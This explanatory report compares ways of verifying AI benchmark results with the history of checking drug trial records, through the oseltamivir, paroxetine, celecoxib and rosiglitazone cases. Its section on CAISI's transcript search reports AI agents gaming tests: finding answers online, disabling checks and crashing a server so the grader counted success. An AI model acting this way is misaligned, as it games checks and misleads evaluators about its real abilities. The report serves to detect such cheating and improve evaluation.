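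Several innocent explanations could account for the difference in scores. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or given the model more computing time, and noted that the two sets of problems differed. OpenAI had said in December that it got its score using a lot of computing power. The released o3 was also a different version that OpenAI had tuned for everyday use and speed.

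The low score is also mild evidence against memorisation. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the released version would probably have remembered some of them and scored higher in Epoch's test. OpenAI should have disclosed its access to the questions, but the difference between the two scores doesn't show that the company misreported anything. To explain the difference fully, an outsider would need the model version, the amount of computing used and the number of attempts at each problem, all of which would be in the log of the December run.

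### Cheating that shows in the logs

A score can also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe an AI tool the centre built to search the transcripts of its past agent tests for cheating. Agents are models that can run code, browse the web and use other tools. A transcript records every step an agent takes, while the score records only whether it passed.

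The search found agents passing tests in ways the designers hadn't intended. In hacking exercises, some looked up published solutions online. In programming tests, some found a newer version of the software in which the bug was already fixed, and others disabled the checks that would have caught their mistakes. On one internal benchmark, some agents flooded the server with traffic until it crashed instead of exploiting a particular security flaw as intended, and the automatic grader counted this as a success.

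The table gives the share of logs in which CAISI found an agent succeeding by cheating. The figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Found newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
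| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the server | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a comparison between models, but the last one could matter a great deal. If a model passed 20% of the CVE-Bench runs and 4.8 percentage points of that came from crashing servers, almost a quarter of its apparent successes would be no evidence that it could exploit the flaws.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic detected cheating without logs by altering common benchmarks so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

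CAISI could read these logs because it had run the tests itself. An evaluator with black-box access gets the same record if the interface returns the model's actions as well as its final answer. When the developer runs the test, outsiders need to ask for the transcripts.

### Contamination, and why the training data settles it

CAISI counts looking up an answer during a test as a form of contamination. The more familiar form is having the answers in the model's training data. Soon after the Llama 4 release, a rumour spread online that Meta had trained the models on test sets. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Al-Dahle, the executive, called this "simply not true". Anyone could download the weights, but Meta had not published the training data, so outsiders couldn't confirm the rumour or rule it out.

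Evaluators with only black-box access can still look for signs that a model has seen benchmark questions in training. One test gives the model the first half of a question and asks it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, including odd, unguessable details, it has almost certainly seen the question. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the question, because a model can learn an answer without being able to reproduce the question, and companies often train models not to reproduce their sources.

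An evaluator can also write new questions in the same style. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 published questions and 70% on 200 new ones. The standard error on the difference is about 4 points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be luck. But the new questions may be harder. To check this, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If the older model does equally well on both, the sets are probably equally hard, and contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

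Grey-box access allows a more precise test of whether a model was trained on a benchmark, because the evaluator can see the model's token probabilities. Benchmarks usually come as a file with the questions in a fixed order. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the file in that order and in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, each order is equally likely to score highest, so the original has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The test can miss a model that was trained on the questions separately or in a different order.

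An evaluator who has the complete training data can search it directly for test questions. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes a study that found more than half of the test samples from several key benchmarks in the training data of the first Llama model. Such a search shows whether the questions were there, but not how much they raised the model's scores. To measure that, the evaluator has to compare the model's scores on questions that appeared in the data with its scores on similar questions that didn't. The evaluator also needs the fine-tuning data, where a few test questions could have a large effect.

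Searching for exact matches also misses training on questions that resemble the test. Singh and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning models on different mixtures of data. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result can't be read as a gain on the Arena. The experiment still shows that a benchmark score can more than double with little improvement on other tasks, and an evaluator could recognise the cause by inspecting the training mixture.

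### What developers leave out

These cases came to light because somebody looked into a particular result. Three surveys instead checked many published reports for missing information.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored how thoroughly each report described the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Only 7 of the 20 specified what model access or other resources the evaluators had, although Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024 that audits should always disclose access. Only 3 gave details such as how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Official guidance may partly explain these omissions, since only 2 of the 21 governance frameworks the paper reviewed asked for disclosure of access and resources.

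A missing detail can change what a result means. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

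Gaps in a company's report can hide how capable a model is. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators later used a harder format, which required the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. From OpenAI's report alone, a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Comparing its scores with those of human experts showed that it beat them on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three.

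Neither example is evidence of concealment. The test's creators recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, and OpenAI stated which format it had used. All three reports predate the STREAM standard. The companies were among the more open ones, since some competitors had published no report for their flagship models.

*Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) covers many more results in less depth, about 102,000 for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, was missing. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On these pairs, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers reported none.

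Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so almost all published scores had no second score to compare against. In the 181 cases where several organisations had published comparable figures, 94 had scores that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and the organisations may have used different settings, so these differences are a reason to check the scores but not to assume that anyone was dishonest. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the survey didn't include.

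All three surveys count gaps in what developers and evaluators published, so they miss any test that a developer ran and never mentioned, like the private ones on Chatbot Arena. Counting those would require a list of planned tests made before anyone knew the results. Medical researchers can use drug trial registers for this, but *Evaluation Cards* found no link to a plan registered in advance for any of its 635 benchmarks.

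## Drug cases in which fuller trial records changed the verdict

Besides registering its trials in advance, a company seeking approval for a drug must give regulators a long report on each trial, and the regulators can ask for the records behind it. Doctors and outside researchers have usually had to rely on short journal articles. The fuller records undermined published claims about oseltamivir, celecoxib and paroxetine, but mostly supported the company in the case of rosiglitazone.

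### The layers of a trial's record

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a comparison treatment, often a placebo (a dummy pill). Trial staff see each patient regularly and record measurements and complaints on case report forms. The company copies these into a database of patient-level data and then summarises the data in a clinical study report. Finally, someone writes a journal article.

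Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, point out that few researchers outside regulatory agencies had heard of these reports, which companies and regulators treated as confidential. The table shows how much each layer of a trial's record can contain, using Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in 275 adolescents, as an example.

| Layer | What it contains | In Study 329 |
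|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Methods, main results and conclusions, in a few pages | Eight outcome measures, and side effects that at least 5% of patients had |
| Clinical study report | The trial's plan, full tables and listings, in hundreds or thousands of pages | 28 outcome measures, and a list of each patient's side effects |
| Patient-level data | Each patient's measurements, in a form that others can reanalyse | Each patient's depression scores, week by week |
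| Case report forms | What trial staff wrote down about each patient | About 77,000 pages |

Information can disappear at each step. In Study 329, when a doctor wrote "sore throat", the company's coders entered "pharyngitis", an inflammation. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) notes that in people taking this kind of antidepressant, a sore throat can also come from a muscle spasm, a side effect on the nervous system. Coders can also split one problem among several headings. If 12% of patients become agitated, and the coders enter a third of them under each of "agitation", "anxiety" and "nervousness", each heading covers only 4% of patients. An article that lists only side effects above 5% would then omit all three.

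Someone with the patient-level data can redo the statistics but may have to accept the company's coding. To check the coding, they need the doctors' original words, which are in the case report forms and sometimes in the listings at the back of the study report.

### Oseltamivir: two regulators, two verdicts

Roche sells the influenza drug oseltamivir as Tamiflu. By the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it, and the US health department had promised that it would cut hospital admissions and save lives. Doshi and colleagues traced most, and perhaps all, such claims to a single 2003 article. In it, Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten Roche trials and concluded that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions.

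The European Medicines Agency accepted that oseltamivir made complications less likely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which knew of the same ten trials, concluded that this was unproven. It required Roche to say so on the label and cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. The FDA had full study reports, while the European agency had only parts of them. That may explain why they disagreed, although agencies can also judge the same evidence differently.

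The FDA's verdict had little effect. According to Doshi and colleagues, the agency never explained why its view differed from others', and never challenged the US health department for promising more than the label allowed. Doctors could have read the label, but the governments buying the drug relied on the more favourable article.

Outside researchers took up the question in July 2009, after a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to Cochrane, an international network that reviews the evidence on treatments. Cohen (2009) quotes the letter in *Complications*. Hayashi had noticed that Cochrane's 2008 review took its conclusion about complications from Kaiser's article without analysing any data itself. Only two of the ten trials had appeared as full journal articles, and those two showed no significant difference in complications. Kaiser's co-authors were four Roche employees and a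 paid Roche consultant.

### The campaign for Roche's reports

The Cochrane team, led by the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, tried to check the ten trials and couldn't. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full study reports "within the coming days". Over the next year and a half it sent about 3,200 pages, covering only parts of the reports. The BMJ lists some of Roche's reasons for refusing the rest: the team had not signed a confidentiality agreement, another group was about to start a similar analysis, the first request had come from journalists, and the team already had 3,200 pages. Jefferson and colleagues replied that those pages were a fraction of what Roche had promised, and that journalists could legitimately help reviewers get data on a drug of such public importance.

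The team then made a freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency, which in 2011 released tens of thousands of pages, still only part of what Roche held. CIDRAP News' *Review renews questions about oseltamivir benefits* (2012) reports that the team identified 67 trials of oseltamivir and a related drug but had to set aside 42 because of missing information or unresolved discrepancies. Trials that Roche had never published accounted for 60% of the patients in its large treatment studies. In the usable trials, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about 21 hours, from an average of 160. It had no effect on hospital admissions in the seven studies that measured them. The team judged the data on complications too poor for a verdict.

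The unpublished reports also included serious adverse events that were missing from the journal articles. One of the two most cited articles didn't mention any, and the other stated that none were related to the drug, although the reports described some as possibly related.

The fuller records also revealed a problem with how Roche's trials identified patients who really had flu. The trials counted patients as infected partly on the basis of a rise in their antibodies, and patients on oseltamivir had 17% lower odds of meeting this test. Randomization had made the two full groups comparable, but the drug itself may have affected who counted as infected. If it suppressed antibodies, the "infected" patients in the drug group would be those with the strongest immune responses, who may have been less likely to develop complications anyway. Readers of the articles could not have known about this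 problem.

Angus Nicoll, who headed the influenza programme at the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, objected that the team ignored observational studies, which compare patients who happened to get the drug with those who didn't. Trials in mostly healthy people are too small to detect an effect on rare, severe complications. Nicoll warned against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. He also pointed out that two Harvard researchers, Miguel Hernán and Marc Lipsitch, had obtained more of the data from the ten trials and found results consistent with fewer complications.

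Roche eventually released its full reports. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used them to review published and unpublished trials together. It found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and did not significantly reduce hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the trials hadn't confirmed these cases with X-rays, and the difference was not significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

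### What the patient-level data added

A year later, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict from more detailed records. In *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015), they analysed patient-level data that Roche had supplied from nine trials with 4,328 patients. Among infected patients, 4.9% of those on oseltamivir had chest complications that needed antibiotics, compared with 8.7% on placebo. Hospital admissions were 0.6% on oseltamivir and 1.7% on placebo. The drug also caused more nausea (9.9% against 6.2%) and vomiting (8.0% against 3.3%).

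A foundation funded the analysis with an unrestricted grant from Roche. In the acknowledgments quoted by CEBM (2015), Dobson and colleagues state that neither the foundation nor Roche had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish. *Oseltamivir for influenza* (2015), a letter co-signed by Cochrane's Chris Del Mar, discussed the results on admissions and complications and pointed out that the finding on admissions came from the infected subgroup.

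Comparing only infected patients probably explains just part of the difference in complications. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and 700 of those on placebo count as infected. With odds 17% lower, about 660 in the drug group would count as infected. If 8.7% of the 700 on placebo have complications, that is 61 people. If the drug did nothing to prevent complications, we would also expect 61 among the 700 comparable patients taking it, including the 40 who no longer count as infected. For the rate among the remaining 660 to fall to 4.9%, or 32 people, 29 of those 40 would need to have complications. That is over 70% of them, compared with 8.7% of infected patients in general, which seems unlikely.

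The uncertain diagnoses also don't fully explain the apparent reduction in chest complications. Doctors in these trials didn't know who was taking the drug, so careless diagnosis should have affected both groups about equally. A modest reduction therefore looks plausible. The evidence on hospital admissions is much weaker because so few patients were admitted.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute over oseltamivir. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, both sides accept that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in healthy adults, but no set of randomised trials can show whether it prevents severe outcomes. Observational studies consistently suggest that it lowers the risk of death in severely ill patients. A 2023 meta-analysis by Hanula and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* pooled 15 trials with about 6,300 outpatients and found no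 significant reduction in hospital admissions.

The FDA was the first to conclude that the evidence on complications was inadequate, and outside researchers later found the problems with the unpublished trials and made them widely known. The study reports made the drug look worse than Kaiser's article had, but the more detailed patient-level data made it look somewhat better.

### Celecoxib: six months of a longer trial

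The evidence against the published account of celecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, was simpler. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, and celecoxib's makers hoped to show that it caused fewer. *Haemoglobin decreases in NSAID users over time* describes their trial, CLASS, which randomly assigned 7,968 patients to celecoxib, ibuprofen or diclofenac for up to 15 months.

The journal article, published in 2000, gave results for the first six months and concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than the other drugs. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, reports that when the article came out, its authors already had 12 months of data showing no such advantage and did not disclose it.

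The company had to give the FDA the whole record, and the agency published its own reviews of the trial. Outside readers could use the FDA's documents to see what the article had omitted. They didn't need patient-level data, because the 12-month totals were enough. Peter Lurie and Allison Zieve later used the case to show what outsiders could learn from FDA files.

The investigators defended leaving out the 12-month results on the grounds that many patients had left the trial by six months, and not equally from each group. Their concern was reasonable. If patients with sensitive stomachs quit ibuprofen or diclofenac early, those who remain tolerate the drugs better, and a real advantage for celecoxib could disappear from the later results. But the investigators should have reported the 12-month results alongside the six-month ones and explained the dropout, so that readers could judge the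 argument for themselves.

Despite the omission, celecoxib may still be gentler on the gut than older drugs. Moore, Makinson and Li (2013), in *Patient-level pooled analysis of adjudicated gastrointestinal outcomes in celecoxib clinical trials*, pooled 52 trials with about 51,000 patients and found fewer serious gut complications on celecoxib. Makinson and Li worked for Pfizer, which sells the drug.

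FDA files also changed the view of a similar painkiller, rofecoxib (Vioxx). An article on a trial with over 8,000 patients reported more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, but attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2002 analysis that added unpublished FDA data found a statistically significant increase in serious events involving blood clots among patients on rofecoxib.

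### Study 329: a failed trial published as a success

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329 in 1994 to test the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks, 93 patients took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. The 2001 journal article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft, starting from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors.

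The FDA, which had the study report, came to the opposite conclusion. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) quotes an FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 and called it "a failed trial", because neither drug did significantly better than placebo. The company's marketing described the same trial as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". According to the New York State Attorney General's office, US doctors wrote over two million prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, a use the FDA had never approved.

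New York sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012 the US government fined the company $3 billion, in part for fraudulently promoting paroxetine (Retraction Watch, *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens*, 2015). The journal article reporting the trial remained in the literature despite many calls to retract it. In 2013 a group of researchers invited companies to correct misreported trials and offered to let independent teams do so if the companies refused. GSK replied that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Le Noury and colleagues then reanalysed the trial.

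### Why the study report was enough to test the benefit

The trial's protocol, the plan the company wrote in advance, named two main outcomes. One was the fall in each patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (P = 0.20). If all three treatments worked equally well, differences at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. The drop on paroxetine was 1.6 points larger than on placebo, less than the 4 points the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The other main outcome, the share of patients who responded, was 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

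These figures matched those in the company's own study report. The article reached a favourable verdict by emphasising four other outcomes, the only ones it reported as significant. None of the four appeared in the protocol or its amendments. According to the study report, they came from an analysis plan that the company drew up about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

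The date of the plan matters because the company tested 28 outcomes in the study report. If a drug does nothing and a company tests 28 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. The outcomes in Study 329 overlapped, so the actual chance was lower, but the example shows why researchers have to choose their outcomes before they see the results. An outsider needed the protocol and the study report to discover the switch, but not the patients' forms.

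In their reanalysis, Le Noury and colleagues followed the protocol by testing all three groups together before comparing any two. They acknowledge that some statisticians would compare each drug with placebo directly, but doing so makes little difference to the main result. A direct comparison of paroxetine with placebo on the Hamilton scale, calculated from the published standard errors, gives a P value of about 0.17.

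### How suicidal events became "emotional lability"

The harms were harder to check because they depended on how the company had coded them. Its coding dictionary put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. Its article also grouped psychiatric side effects with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". Headaches and dizziness made up 77% of the nervous system events on placebo but only 47% on paroxetine, so the combined total hid much of the psychiatric difference between the groups.

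Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original wording, listed in an appendix of the study report, with MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators now use. They did this without seeing which drug each patient had taken. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injuring behaviour according to each source.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
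| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The increase comes partly from recoding and partly from events that happened while patients were coming off the drug after the eight weeks. The reanalysis counted these events, which the company had assigned to a later phase of the trial. Two of the patients in the last row, one on imipramine and one on placebo, were only possible cases.

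Le Noury and colleagues did not run significance tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. A rough calculation shows how much the coding matters. A gap at least as large as 5 cases on paroxetine and 1 on placebo would arise by chance about 20% of the time, compared with about 2% for 11 and 2. They acknowledge that coding a few borderline cases differently would change the counts.

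The researchers then asked GSK for the case report forms. After negotiation, GSK made all 77,000 pages available, but only through a remote desktop that displayed one page at a time and didn't allow printing. They spent about 1,000 hours examining the forms of 93 patients, chosen because they had left the trial or become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms.

For the 31 paroxetine patients in this sample, the forms contained 159 adverse events, while the study report listed 136. For the 22 placebo patients, the figures were 77 and 67. The report omitted 14% of the events on paroxetine and 13% on placebo. More than half of the omitted paroxetine events were psychiatric. Le Noury and colleagues conclude that researchers need the forms to analyse harms properly. But because the omission rates in this sample were nearly equal, the omissions distorted the comparison between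 groups less than the coding did. Nobody has checked the other 182 patients' forms in the same way.

The reanalysts had interests of their own. David Healy had testified for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and lawyers in a case against the company had paid Jon Jureidini for expert analysis. The team published its coding and data tables so others could check them. The FDA had found 13 years earlier that the trial failed on its main outcomes. The outside researchers added a full public account of the trial, including harms that the article had obscured.

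### The FDA recodes 25 trials

FDA staff had also noticed the coding of suicidal events long before the reanalysis. In April 2002 GSK sent the agency its trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents. Andrew Mosholder, who reviewed them for the FDA, saw no need for further studies after approval (Mosholder 2002, *Clinical Review*). But some of the events that GSK had coded as "emotional lability" looked suicidal, and he asked the company to clarify.

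CBS News' *Antidepressant Warnings Weighed* reports that the data GSK sent in May 2003 suggested a link between paroxetine and suicidal actions in children. The FDA issued a public warning about the drug in June and asked every antidepressant maker to resubmit clinical trial data in July. It also prevented Mosholder from testifying about the link at a meeting in February 2004, so staff at a regulator that holds the records may still disagree about what to tell the public.

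Each company might have coded similar events differently, so the FDA had nine outside experts on suicide classify the events using a single set of definitions. Three experts rated each event. They classified 427 events from 25 trials and identified 26 possibly suicidal ones that the companies had missed. In the pooled results, about 4% of young patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% on placebo. None of these patients died by suicide.

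On 15 October 2004, the FDA ordered companies to put its strongest kind of warning on all antidepressants. Psychiatric News' *FDA Issues Controversial Black-Box Warning* quotes the warning that the drugs "increase the risk of suicidal thinking and behavior" in children and adolescents.

The regulator made this discovery. Outside researchers could later reanalyse Study 329 because a company released that trial's records, but only someone who could demand records from every manufacturer could see a pattern across 25 trials. The experts needed descriptions of individual events because the totals already contained the coding errors.

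Reviewers of antidepressants still have to deal with trials of this kind. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (August 2026), Gong, Zeng and colleagues set out to use only results for adolescents that they could verify at source, and examined how much older trials with serious data problems influenced their estimates.

### Rosiglitazone: when the files supported the company

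Rosiglitazone, which GSK sells as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Early trials had shown more heart problems among patients taking it, so in 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term study, which became the RECORD trial.

In 2007, before RECORD finished, the outside researchers Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, many of which GSK had never published in journals. They could do this because GSK had put results on a public register, which it had agreed to create when it settled the New York lawsuit over paroxetine. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

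The finding rested on 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among the others. *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes* summarises the criticisms that the absolute risk was only 0.2 percentage points higher and that the analysis left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Those trials can't show the relative risk, but they do suggest that the absolute risk is small. An FDA advisory committee nevertheless voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to a higher risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a history of this group of drugs.

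The RECORD trial, whose final results came out in 2009, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the main result as a hazard ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16), which means that patients on rosiglitazone died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalized for them at almost the same rate as patients on other diabetes drugs.

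The results were worth checking because GSK had paid for the trial, and doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A doctor who believed the drug was safe might have been less likely to report chest pain as a possible heart attack. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, examined individual patients' files and reported that the trial's count left out some serious heart problems among people on rosiglitazone. That year the FDA severely restricted the drug, and the European regulator took it off the market.

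The FDA then asked for an independent review of the whole trial. Specialists at the Duke Clinical Research Institute went back to the patient records and decided again which deaths, heart attacks and strokes should count. Their results confirmed RECORD's original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

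Marciniak and the Duke team both used the deepest layer of records but reached different conclusions. A reviewer who searches for missed events in one group will probably find some, because any large trial has mistakes. Reviewers can tell whether the mistakes favour the drug only if they apply the same rules to every patient in both groups. If a trial missed 15 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 14 on the other drugs, a list of the 15 would look damning, but adding all 29 would hardly change the comparison.

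The Duke review was also limited because its specialists could reclassify the events in the files but couldn't recover symptoms that doctors had never recorded. *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure* calls the decision to keep prescribing rosiglitazone in the United States controversial and notes that RECORD itself found more heart failure in patients on the drug.

RECORD also had too few heart attacks to settle the question Nissen and Wolski raised. Its hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no increase and the 43% increase from the 2007 analysis. The regulator had raised the suspicion about RECORD's files, and the review it arranged largely dismissed that suspicion. The review therefore gave good reason to trust RECORD's count of events, but much less reason to conclude that the drug was safe for the heart.

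## How often fuller records change results in medicine, and how far this applies to AI

The disputes over oseltamivir, celecoxib, paroxetine and rosiglitazone became famous because a published result looked wrong, so they can't show how often fuller records change results. Estimating that rate requires a larger set of trials, preferably not chosen because they looked suspicious. Studies of the rate report anything from almost no change to false data in nearly half of trials, partly because they compared different kinds of records.

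### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The agency also receives each trial's plan before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or switch its main outcome. In 2008 a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner used these files as a complete list of antidepressant trials and compared them with the journal articles. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer drugs. It counted a trial as transparently published if the trial's article agreed with the FDA about whether the drug had clearly beaten placebo on the main outcome.

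| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs, and years of approval | 12, from 1987 to 2002 | 4, from 2008 to 2013 |
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of those, transparently published | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Average effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

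The FDA judged half the trials in each group positive, and nearly all of these were published as positive. For the older drugs, most of the trials that the FDA did not judge positive were either left unpublished or also published as positive. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) noted that published reports almost always claimed significant results.

The effect size is the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. If that standard deviation is 8 points on a depression scale, the older drugs beat placebo by about 2.5 points in the FDA's files and 3.3 points in the journals. Using the FDA's fuller record reduces the apparent benefit by about a quarter for the older drugs and a sixth for the newer ones, but both groups still beat placebo on average.

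Among the newer drugs, companies never published six of the fifteen trials that the FDA did not judge positive. Five of the six tested vilazodone, and a later review called them "astonishingly unfavorable". Two trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a joint article, which reported a significant benefit using a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the original method and found a nonsignificant effect size of 0.10.

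The size of the distortion also depends on which doses the analysis includes. When the team counted only the newer drugs' clearly approved doses, the effect size was 0.33 in both the files and the journals. The FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so companies had less reason to hide those results.

In 2005, journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required them to report results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably explain much of the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have helped.

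This required fairly shallow access to records. The team needed a complete list of trials and the regulator's summary of each, but no patient-level data.

Adding missing trials often makes much less difference. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* added 29 trials to 20 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, and on average the pooled results did not change. The new trials typically carried about 10% of the total weight. If a meta-analysis reports an effect size of 0.40, a new trial with that weight and no effect lowers it only to 0.36. Turner's team added back far more, since 36% of the patient groups taking the older drugs had no published results. Eleven of the 29 trials had already appeared in journals, so the original reviewers had overlooked them and the companies had not hidden them.

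### What patient-level data adds to detection

An FDA summary can reveal a missing trial but may not reveal invented patients. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) comes closest to measuring what deeper access adds. Carlisle, an editor of the journal, checked 526 trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements for 153 of them, and only the manuscript and supporting documents, such as the registered plan, for the other 373.

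Carlisle counted data as false if they included copied figures, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values or wrong calculations, whether or not this was deliberate. By this standard, Carlisle found false data in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without. Carlisle judged 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without to be so flawed that a journal would have retracted them, and called these "zombie" trials.

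The trials with spreadsheets may have contained more false data to begin with, because nobody assigned trials at random to the two groups. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. After that, the journal routinely asked for them from researchers in Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for data on every trial it had provisionally accepted, according to Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*.

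Comparing the periods before and after the policy change is fairer, because it includes every trial from each period, with or without a spreadsheet. The last row of the table uses Carlisle's counts by country.

| Comparison | Little or no patient-level data | More patient-level data |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without and with spreadsheets | 6 of 373 false (2%) | 67 of 153 false (44%) |
| All trials, before and after the change | 12 of 314 false (4%) | 61 of 212 false (29%) |
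| Trials from mainland China, before and after | 4 of 47 false (9%) | 23 of 49 false (47%) |

The new policy raised the share of trials with spreadsheets by 60 percentage points, from 5% to 65%, and the share with detected false data by 25 points. If the submissions were otherwise similar in the two periods, about four in ten of the extra spreadsheets (25/60) exposed false data that Carlisle would have missed in the manuscript. The Chinese trials support this, because they all come from one country and the number with spreadsheets still rose from 8 of 47 to 48 of 49. Better detection therefore probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 44%. The four-in-ten estimate applies mainly to the countries on the journal's list and may be too high for others.

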